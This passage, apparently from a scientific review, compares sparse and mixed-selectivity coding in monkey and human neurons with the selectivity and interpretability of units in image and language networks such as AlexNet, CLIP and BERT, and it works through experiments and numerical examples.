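The weaker responses carry information too. A readout that used the whole population identified the image correctly 54% of the time in the first monkey and 38% in the second, compared with 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it was right 28% and 21% of the time, about half as often. Full accuracy required roughly the strongest 30% to 40%. The few strongest responses therefore carry much of the information about an image, but a later stage that ignored the others would lose much of the rest.

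A newer study, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), found many neurons whose responses are not sparse. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues used electrodes to record 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to estimate how the neuron would respond to 1.2 million images. In both areas, neurons ranged continuously from those that were highly selective to those that responded to most images in a graded way.

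Many of the less sparse neurons fired steadily even when the screen was grey. Their firing rose above this level in response to one kind of feature and fell below it in response to a different kind. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that this lets one neuron do the work of two. Coefficients in Olshausen and Field's model can also be negative, but the negative feature is always the exact reverse of the positive one, such as a dark bar in place of a light one.

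The two methods probably have opposite biases. Tang and colleagues identified neurons by increases in brightness, so they could easily have missed neurons that images mainly suppress, and they imaged only an upper layer of V1. Electrodes, by contrast, tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. V1 may therefore contain many very selective neurons alongside many broadly tuned ones, but the proportions are uncertain.

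### Other routes to the same receptive fields

Simple-cell receptive fields are weaker evidence for sparse coding if other objectives produce them too. Algorithms that make their outputs as independent as possible also learn localised, oriented patterns from natural images. For these images, independent outputs also tend to be sparse, so independence is not a serious rival to sparseness. Spratling's model uses predictive coding, in which feedback connections predict the activity of an earlier stage, and its first stage learns similar patterns. Karantzas and colleagues predicted the responses of their V1 neurons with the first layer of a network originally trained to classify photographs, a task that does not explicitly require sparseness. After they adjusted it to the recordings, its predictions were good enough to use for 98% of the neurons.

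Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their original model also does not explain why some simple cells respond to movement in only one direction, or why neurons at later stages of the visual pathway respond in highly nonlinear ways.

Olshausen and Field established that the main spatial properties of simple cells follow from the statistics of natural scenes and two requirements, preserving the image and keeping the code sparse. Their model thus predicts the cells' tuning, which principal component analysis failed to do. This doesn't show that V1 minimises their objective. The same algorithm recovered striped patches from artificial images because those images were made of striped patches. A learned dictionary is mainly evidence about the data, and showing that a network represents the data in the same way requires evidence from the network itself.

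## Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons

In the two-pixel example of sparse coding, one unit responded only to the combination of both pixels. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex (PFC), a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and following rules, often respond to combinations too. For example, a neuron may fire for an object during one task but not another. This *mixed selectivity* makes neurons hard to label, and the idea was unpopular at first. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall in *Mixed selectivity* that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of turning the cortex into "a bowl of porridge". They argue that mixing lets a simple readout apply complicated rules.

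### The exclusive-or problem

Their example is a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and later finds one of these fruits, which it has never eaten. It should eat only if the fruit matches the smell. Suppose one unit is on when the breath smells of strawberry, and a second unit is on when the fruit is a strawberry. If we plot one unit's activity against the other's, the four possible situations are the corners of a square. A linear readout fires for the points on one side of a straight line across the plane.

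Four situations form 16 groups, and a straight line can separate 14 of these groups from the remaining situations. The two exceptions are the diagonals of the square, which are the two situations with a match and the two without. In the two without a match, exactly one of the two units is on, so this group is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of the units. A linear readout therefore can't implement the mouse's rule, for the same reason that it couldn't pick out black circles and red triangles in the semi-local code.

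If a third unit is on only when both of the others are, it lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, and the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat surface can now separate any of the 16 possible groups of corners from the rest. For the mouse's rule, the readout can use weights of −1, −1 and 2 and fire if the weighted sum exceeds −0.5.

| Breath | Fruit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Weighted sum | Eat? |
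|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Banana | Strawberry | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Strawberry | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A neuron with a threshold can act as the third unit by adding up the first two and firing only if the total exceeds 1.5. If it fired in proportion to the total, the square would tilt but stay flat, and the readout could still make only 14 groups. Tye and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of neuron. A neuron with *pure* selectivity responds to one variable. A neuron with *linear mixed* selectivity responds to a weighted sum of several statistically independent variables. A neuron with *nonlinear mixed* selectivity responds to several variables in a way that no weighted sum of the separate variables can describe.

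The benefit of nonlinear mixing grows quickly with the number of variables. With pure units for three binary variables, a linear readout can make 104 of the 256 possible groups. With five variables, it can make about 95,000 of 4.3 billion. For a linear readout to make every group, the mixed neurons also have to differ from one another, since a thousand copies of the mouse's third unit would add no more dimensions than one copy.

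### Counting what a readout can do

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for this benefit in earlier recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral PFC of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them over a delay. In one task, recognition, it released a bar when the same sequence appeared again. In the other, recall, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks give 24 conditions.

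Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables. One fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

The dimensionality of a code is the smallest number of axes needed to locate all its activity patterns, here one for each condition. Noise makes it hard to measure directly because it scatters the patterns along extra axes, so the code seems to have more dimensions than it does. Rigotti and colleagues therefore estimated how many of the about 16.8 million ways of dividing the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. They trained each readout on some trials and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by fitting noise. They took the base-2 logarithm of this number as the dimensionality, so the maximum is 24. This formula is meant for large numbers of conditions. For the mouse, it would give 3.8 without the third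 unit and 4 with it, although the third unit increases the number of dimensions from two to three.

During the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions approached 24. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity gave fewer than eight. This is expected, because a pure code needs three dimensions to separate four objects, and so needs seven in total, three for each of the two objects and one for the task.

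To see how the estimate grows with population size, the researchers had to add artificial neurons to the 237 real ones. They made these by relabelling the objects, for example treating a neuron's responses to A, B, C and D as responses to B, D, A and C. Relabelling cannot turn a pure neuron into a mixed one, but it can increase the number of combinations that mixed neurons cover. A single neuron that fired only for C followed by A in the recall task would yield neurons for all 12 sequences in that task, and thus 12 dimensions. The researchers report checking that relabelling added no artificial dimensions, but the near-maximal figure still depends on the assumption that the PFC treats the four objects alike.

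A code with one dedicated neuron per condition would also have the maximum dimensionality, just as Thorpe's local code lets a readout pick out any group of coloured shapes. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out this explanation because the code they found was fairly dense and the most selective responses contributed little to its dimensionality. A linear readout can therefore have the flexibility of a local code without any cells dedicated to single conditions. This removes one possible argument for grandmother cells, that the brain needs them so later neurons can treat each situation separately.

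Averaging can hide such mixed signals. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second for object A in the recognition task and for object B in the recall task, but not for B in recognition or A in recall. Its average rate is the same in both tasks, so a conventional analysis would find no information about the task. Rigotti and colleagues added noise to every neuron to equalize its average rates in the two tasks, and could still decode the task from the population. A single weighted sum of such neurons also has the same average in both tasks, so it could not separate the tasks without errors. Decoding the task perfectly would require combining several such sums.

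### When the monkeys made mistakes

If the monkeys depend on high dimensionality, dimensionality should be lower when they make mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The estimated dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate or the variability of single neurons did not explain the drop.

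A readout could identify both objects equally well on error and correct trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part.

This fits the idea that the monkeys need nonlinear mixing to turn what they remember into the right eye movements, but the evidence is correlational. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that influences outside the experimenters' control disturb nonlinear responses more than linear ones. If so, a lapse of attention could cause both the error and the lower dimensionality, even if the monkey did not use the extra dimensions.

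### How common is mixing?

Tye and colleagues consider mixed selectivity ubiquitous and say that pure selectivity occurs mostly where sensory signals enter the cortex and motor signals leave it. Others have found less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded to only one variable (a number, its place in the order or the decision), while others responded to combinations.

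Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as a variable. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if the two forms of praise are separate variables, but pure if the variable is praise in general. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a maze task in which mice had to choose a direction by the exclusive-or of two cues. On correct trials, their choice matched the exclusive-or, so a neuron that was nonlinearly mixed for the cues was also pure for the choice.

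Researchers also apply the term "mixed selectivity" to different things. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* counts several kinds of unit in a trained artificial network as mixed, including the 11% that responded to both red and green stimuli. Under Tye and colleagues' definition, red and green are two values of one variable, so the 22% of units that responded to both a task rule and a stimulus fit that definition better.

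Mixing also arises without learning. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated network with random connections showed mixed selectivity. A single mixed neuron is therefore weak evidence that the brain has learned to mix the variables the neuron responds to. However, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* that random connections explain only part of the selectivity in the PFC, and that a simple rule for rewiring them reproduces the observed pattern.

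### Do the neurons form groups?

If each neuron mixes variables in its own way, the neurons in a population should vary continuously rather than form separate types. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes such populations as having no cell categories.

In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported the opposite in rats. They grouped neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, by their responses in a task that combined ambiguous odours with different rewards. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched a variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. A neuron that seemed to mix odour and reward could therefore encode a single variable that the rat computed from both. Neurons that send signals to the striatum, a structure involved in selecting actions, mostly encoded a single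 variable, the overall value of the choice.

Lorenzo Posani, Fusi and colleagues later surveyed many areas of the mouse cortex and found that groups of neurons within an area are rare outside the primary sensory areas. The two results are compatible if the orbitofrontal cortex is unusual, or if groups appear only when researchers describe neurons by the variables the animal computes. The survey used a single task, which makes the areas comparable but may not reveal the variables that matter in each.

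Recordings from the human hippocampus are also evidence against strict types. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 726 neurons recorded while 21 people used a joystick to chase prey on a screen. About 29% of the neurons tracked the position of the player's own figure, 26% the prey being chased and 19% another prey. If these properties were independent, about 1.5% of neurons would track all three, but 10.5% did. For each pair of positions, the researchers scored each neuron by how strongly one position changed its firing compared with the other. The scores clustered around equal influence instead of splitting into two groups.

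The large overlap is evidence against separate neurons for each figure, but independent random mixing wouldn't produce it either. Some neurons seem more involved than others in tracking positions. The player also has to stay close to the prey to catch it, so their positions are correlated, which could exaggerate the overlap.

### What mixing costs

Mixing variables in a neuron's response can make each variable harder to recover. In many visual areas, a neuron's response to two objects is close to a weighted average of its responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, calculated how accurately an ideal readout could recover both objects from such responses.

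Separating mixed signals can amplify noise, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the first neuron responds to stimuli of strengths *a* and *b* with 0.75*a* + 0.25*b*, and the second with 0.25*a* + 0.75*b*. Adding 1.5 times the first response to −0.5 times the second cancels *b* and recovers *a*. But if each response contains independent noise with a variance of 1, the estimate of *a* has a variance of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5.

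| Weights for the two stimuli | Variance of the recovered value |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 13 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Recovery impossible |

Equal weights are somewhat less harmful in a large population, because neurons that prefer different stimuli respond to different changes. This helps little when the two stimuli are similar. Orhan and Ma found that mixing reduced accuracy by several orders of magnitude for some pairs of stimuli. In their model, going from no mixing to equal mixing did more harm than halving every neuron's response or doubling its noise variance. Varying the weights across neurons reduced the harm but did not remove it.

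The damage comes from overlap between the neurons' weights, not from mixing itself. Suppose one neuron responds to (*a* + *b*)/√2 and the other to (*a* − *b*)/√2. Both neurons are fully mixed, but the variance of each recovered value is 1, as with pure neurons. Orhan and Ma prove that weights like these, with equal lengths and at right angles, are optimal for neurons with uncorrelated noise. This code is a rotation of the pure code. Neurons that average cannot use it because one of its weights is negative.

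Nonlinear mixing can make a code more reliable. Suppose a pure code has one unit for each of two shapes and one for each of two colours. Each object activates two of the four units at a rate of 1, so the responses to two objects with the same shape but different colours are √2, or about 1.4, apart. A code with one unit for each combination of shape and colour also needs four units, but each object activates only one. If that unit fires at a rate of 2, the total activity is the same, but the responses to any two objects are about 2.8 apart, so noise of a fixed size is less likely to confuse them. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* reports that some nonlinear mixing almost always gives more reliable and efficient codes than none.

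This advantage requires more neurons. With ten shapes and ten colours, the pure code needs 20 units and the combined code needs 100. Mixing 20 binary variables in every possible way would take about a million neurons. Tye and colleagues think the brain avoids this by mixing only the variables that the current task requires. Two tasks with ten variables each would need only about 2,000 neurons, if something can select the right variables at the right time. They suggest that rhythms in brain activity and chemicals such as dopamine do this, but how it works is still uncertain.

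### Flexibility and generalisation

High dimensionality can also make it harder to generalize to new situations. Researchers measure this by training a linear readout under some conditions and testing it under others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates the test with red and blue triangles and circles. A readout learns to tell the shapes apart using only red examples and is then tested on blue ones.

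Suppose one unit is on for circles, a second is on for blue, and a third computes the exclusive-or of the other two, responding with strength *k* to red circles and blue triangles. The readout learns the direction from the red triangle to the red circle and sets its threshold halfway between them. It should give a value above the threshold for a blue circle and below it for a blue triangle.

| Strength *k* of the third unit | Threshold | Blue triangle | Blue circle | Result for blue | Possible groups |
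|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Correct | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 | Correct | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No distinction | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | Reversed | 16 |

The trade-off depends on the strength of the third unit. A weak one makes every grouping possible and still allows generalisation, but a strong one prevents generalisation. In 2020, Silvia Bernardi, Fusi and colleagues found both properties together in the PFC and hippocampus of monkeys. Readouts for several task variables generalised to new conditions, and linear readouts could also separate many other groupings of the same conditions.

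*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* found the expected relation between dimensionality and generalisation. High-frequency stimulation blocked signals to the cortex from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. This raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before movements, and readouts generalised less well.

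Learning can move the PFC from one kind of code towards the other. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons in two macaques, starting with the animals' first session on an exclusive-or rule. On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. Blue then square and green then diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairs did not. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, but they increasingly looked away too soon on unrewarded trials, which showed that they were learning the rule.

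At first, the researchers could decode the colour, the shape and their exclusive-or, and the neurons' selectivity resembled random mixing. Over training, the colour and shape became harder to decode, as did the shape's width, which never affected the reward, but the exclusive-or remained as easy to decode. Colour, shape and width together give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The average decoding accuracy over all 35 fell, so the code had become less flexible. When the monkeys later applied the rule to new stimuli, the activity patterns for the new and old stimuli lined up along a shared axis.

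This seems to conflict with the near-maximal dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in trained monkeys, but those monkeys had to switch between two tasks and remember 12 sequences, whereas Wójcik's had only one rule to learn. The exclusive-or also determined the reward there, so a neuron that became selective for it may have signalled only whether to expect a reward. In that case, it would be purely selective for the variable that mattered most to the monkey.

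The change can also happen within a single trial. When monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same, their prefrontal activity first combined each number with its place in the order, then shifted to a low-dimensional code for the decision. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that this code generalised to new pairs of numbers.

### Mixed and polysemantic units

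A neuron with mixed selectivity can look exactly like a polysemantic one. If we knew nothing about the task, a neuron that fires for two unrelated objects would seem to have no single meaning. But the usual explanations of mixed selectivity and superposition differ in important ways.

| | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the code represents | A few task variables | Many features |
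| How often each is present | On every trial | Rarely |
| Dimensions | More than a pure code needs | Fewer than there are features |
| What the code gains | More groups that a linear readout can select | Room for more features |
| Main cost | More neurons, often poorer generalisation | Interference between active features |

Nonlinear mixing differs from superposition most basically in the number of dimensions. It expands a few variables into many dimensions, as the third unit did for the mouse, while superposition represents more features than there are dimensions. Superposition also works only if most features are absent at any moment, but every trial of the monkeys' memory task had a first object, a second object and a task.

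If each of the 24 conditions is instead counted as a separate feature, only one feature is present at a time, which is sparse enough for superposition. But if the estimate of nearly 24 dimensions is right, there was almost one dimension per condition, so the conditions barely had to share dimensions. Five on-off units could give each condition its own pattern, but a linear readout could then group the conditions in far fewer ways, and the population would lose the flexibility that made mixed selectivity attractive. Prefrontal recordings are thus poor evidence that the brain uses superposition.

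The argument from flexibility applies only partly to artificial networks. Tye and colleagues point out that a network trained on one task may need only a few specific nonlinear combinations rather than a high-dimensional code. Diverse mixing is most useful when a population has to support tasks it was not shaped for, or switch between many. A language model may be closer to this situation than to a single-task network, but that has to be tested, because its units could respond to several things for other reasons. Almost any unit that sums several inputs and applies a threshold will show some mixing, as the random network did.

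Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by presenting features alone and together. If a unit's response to a pair differs greatly from the sum of its responses to each feature, the unit may be computing something from the combination, such as a match. But a threshold can also cause this difference when two superposed features happen to share a unit. Checking whether later units use the combination is therefore more informative.

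The analogy holds only for questions of method. As in the oxidation example, an apparently polysemantic unit may respond to a single variable the researcher hasn't thought of. Olah's warning about linear probes also applies, because in a code of maximal dimensionality a probe can pick out any group of conditions, however arbitrary. Testing the probe on new conditions helps. If a probe trained to detect anger in letters also works on film dialogue, the network probably represents anger in a similar way in both. If it works only on letters, the probe may have found one of the many groupings a high-dimensional code allows.

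## Object-selective units in image-recognition networks

Researchers can run an image-recognition network on its entire training set and check directly whether a unit responds to all members of one category and to nothing else, a test that is not possible in a patient with electrodes in the brain. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2014 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards.

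AlexNet, a 2012 network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its output layer has one unit per category, so it is local for categories by design. Units in earlier layers could come to respond to anything that helps the network classify images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms, had developed detectors for objects in them, such as lamps. Gale, Martin and colleagues, including Bowers (2020), argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that such claims depend on how one measures selectivity.

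### One butterfly unit, several scores

Gale and colleagues showed AlexNet about 1.3 million photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 5,210 units in the last three layers before the output and scored each one in several ways. The table gives the monarch butterfly scores for unit 1199, which is in the first of two fully connected layers.

| Measure | What it captures | Score |
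|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that show monarchs | 0.98 |
| Recall at the same threshold | Share of all monarch images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Class selectivity index | Average response to monarchs compared with all other images | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Localist selectivity | Whether every monarch image activates the unit more than any other image does | No |

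Of the 60 images that activated the unit most, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of about 0.98. The 2014 study counted any unit with a precision above 0.75 as an object detector. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch images, so the unit's recall is 59/1,241, or about 0.05. Of those monarch images, 72 did not activate the unit at all.

At a lower threshold, the unit responds to more monarchs but also to more other images. Gale and colleagues report that at the best threshold, more than 99% of the images that activate the unit are not monarchs (their other figures imply slightly less than 99%). This figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other images, about 85% of the images that activated it would not be monarchs. An informedness of 0.82 means that unit 1199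 responds to at least 82% of monarchs and at most 18% of other images. Its activation is therefore good evidence of a monarch, but not enough to identify one alone.

The class selectivity index is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the unit's average response to its preferred category and *b* its average response to all other images. Because it uses averages, the index can be high even if only one image in a category activates the unit, as long as nothing else does. It can also be close to zero for a unit that responds strongly to everything but slightly more to every member of one category. One unit in AlexNet scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

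These differences affect conclusions about whole layers. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. None of the 5,210 units was localist. The closest was another monarch unit, which responded more strongly to 8% of monarch images than to any non-monarch image.

The localist standard is strict, since a unit fails it with a single exception among 721,536 images. A more important limitation is that nearly all the scores measure selectivity for AlexNet's trained categories. A unit that responded perfectly to an orange-and-black wing pattern would score poorly as a monarch detector. Gale and colleagues accept that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere. Their results rule out units local for the trained categories in the layers they tested, but not units local for other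 features.

In one test that did not depend on the categories, they used a second network to generate images that strongly activated each unit, then asked volunteers whether a unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of output units, but for only 3% to 4% of units in the two earlier layers tested. Volunteers were to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so this test would also have missed a unit selective for a wing pattern.

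The group also examined two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, in which an earlier study had identified bus detectors. For each of these units, at most 58 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed a bus. Only 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses, so 58 is nearly 200 times the number expected by chance, but the units were still far from responding only to buses.

Bowers had argued that networks learn local units when they must represent several items at once. AlexNet processes one image at a time, so its lack of such units fits his account. Gale and colleagues point out that the networks that did learn local units were also much smaller than AlexNet, which could explain the difference equally well.

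### People and places in CLIP

CLIP learned to match images from the internet with their captions, which often name people, places and brands. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in its image-processing half that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider", drawings of Spider-Man and photographs of people dressed as him. The researchers compare it with the Halle Berry neuron in the human brain.

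The researchers studied a unit for Donald Trump more closely, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Politicians who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit more weakly. In a sample of 50 units from the same layer, they considered 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%.

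Concept cells show a similar mixture of invariance and association. The Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, and CLIP has a unit for the series *Friends* that responds to Aniston. But most people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own, and CLIP represents them with combinations of units. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, adds that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers could not find a unit for the city.

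The two kinds of unit also develop differently and probably do different jobs. A concept cell can come to respond to a new acquaintance within a day or two, while CLIP's units formed during training on a large collection of captioned images. People can probably perceive pictures without their concept cells, whereas CLIP's units carry information for recognising objects. Goh and colleagues built a readout that used only three units per category on average, and its top five predictions included the correct ImageNet category 56% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. In this respect, CLIP's units are closer than concept cells to the visual grandmother cells that Bowers defended.

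CLIP also confuses a thing with its name in a way that people do not. When Goh and colleagues put the word "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. They avoid the term "concept neurons" because it could lead readers to overinterpret the units, and instead compare the units to topics in a collection of texts.

Some polysemantic units in CLIP respond to things linked only by similar words. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The shared letters could explain this, as with *blur* and *blue* in the reading model, but the CLIP unit also responds to other things associated with each of the three. Goh and colleagues have not ruled out coincidence, since any two concepts could overlap in many ways.

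### Removing selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks depend on their selective units by fixing units at zero, one at a time, and measuring overall performance. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing units with a high class selectivity index reduced performance no more than removing other units. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, removing highly selective units reduced performance less (the rank correlation between selectivity and the drop in performance was −0.43). This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues concluded that research on highly selective units may be misleading.

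Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy for each category separately. They used a version of AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on pictures of waterfalls by 50 points.

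The two measures disagree because overall accuracy averages across categories. If each category has the same number of test images, a loss of 50 points in one of 365 categories lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Small gains in other categories can reduce this drop further. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy by half a point in every category would seem more than three times as important, although no category depended on it much. Ranking units by overall accuracy therefore favours those that help a little in every category, and selective units are unlikely to be among them.

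This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where a 50-point drop in accuracy on one of the ten categories would lower overall accuracy by five points. The negative correlation there probably comes more from the early layers, whose units respond to simple features that many categories share.

With 365 categories and 200 test images for each, almost any change to the network will seem to damage some category by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected category than removing a single unit. They also used units' selectivity scores to predict which of the 365 categories removing each unit would damage most, and were right for 38% of the units in networks they had not used to fit the predictions.

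Some selective units matter, but they don't have to represent a category the network was trained on. The network had no category for beds, but removing the bed unit made it worse at recognizing several categories in which beds are useful evidence. It could still recognize each of them to some extent, so other units must carry some of the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that different units can represent the same feature, so removing one of them may have little effect. In such cases, removing several units together is a better test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which removing one unit at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while removing many suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

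### Training for and against selectivity

Removing a unit also cannot show whether the network had to become selective, because the other units developed with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the training objective by adding the average class selectivity index of all units, multiplied by a number α. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The table shows the results for an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

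| α | Average class selectivity index | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from normal |
| 5 | Higher than normal | About 25% |

Reducing class selectivity almost to zero in a network trained on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. Networks therefore learn more class selectivity than they need, and increasing it further seriously harms their accuracy.

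A network could satisfy the new objective by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Suppose one unit responds at 3 to cats and 1 to dogs, and another responds at 1 to cats and 3 to dogs. Each has an index of 0.5. But three times the first unit's response minus the second's is 8 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives an index of 1. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as α became more negative, so the selectivity had not just moved from single units to combinations.

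The last two convolutional layers were an exception, because their most selective combinations remained about as selective whatever the value of α. The network may have kept directions for categories in these layers but spread them over several units. The experiment is thus stronger evidence against a need for single selective units than against a need for selective directions.

The index also measures selectivity only for categories. Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that they did not know whether their results would apply to selectivity for features. For example, in a network that classifies places, training against class selectivity would not necessarily penalise a bed unit if beds appeared in many kinds of place.

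The importance of selectivity also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class-selective units matter for learning in the first passes through the data. It also summarises a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to images designed to fool them, while discouraging it made them more robust to natural distortions. Accuracy on ordinary test images therefore doesn't capture everything that selective units contribute.

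### Coherent examples from random directions

Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this method can produce convincing interpretations of arbitrary directions. BERT, a language model from 2018, represents each sentence with 768 units in its final layer. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels.

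The Quora questions that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the most activating sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one source would have had a clear but incomplete interpretation of the unit.

As a control, annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences from a single source. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a unit, some contained those with the highest activation along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some contained random sentences.

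| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are small, so units could plausibly produce patterns up to about 20 percentage points more or less often than random directions. Even so, a high rate of coherent examples is not evidence that BERT's units have a special meaning.

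Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar patterns of activity, so they form clusters. The cluster furthest out in a given direction supplies most of that direction's strongest examples. Sentences from another source occupy a different part of the space, so a different cluster lies furthest out. In the novels, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given unit's axis in 27% of the cases tested. In about 6% of cases, it changed in the same direction in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages, so some directions did have a meaning that carried over between sources.

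The same argument applies to brains. If related people evoke similar patterns of activity across the medial temporal lobe, even an arbitrarily tuned neuron that responds to one of them will tend to respond to the others. A response to both Aniston and Kudrow is then weak evidence that a neuron stands for *Friends*. Likewise, if all pictures of Aniston evoke nearly the same pattern, a neuron that responds to one picture will probably respond to the others, and the invariance is a property of the population as much as of the neuron. But an arbitrarily tuned neuron would usually give graded responses to many other people, so arbitrary tuning does not readily explain why the Aniston neuron stayed almost silent for most other pictures.

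A unit can therefore have several meanings even when its top examples are coherent, or a single meaning even when they are incoherent, as they were for the monkeys' axis neurons. Testing weaker responses helps in both cases. One unit in CLIP responds most strongly to flags, country names and other symbols of African countries such as Ghana. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images across its activation range and found that its moderate responses depended mainly on the ethnicity of the people shown. These responses are much more common, so a description based on the strongest images would have missed most of what activates the unit.

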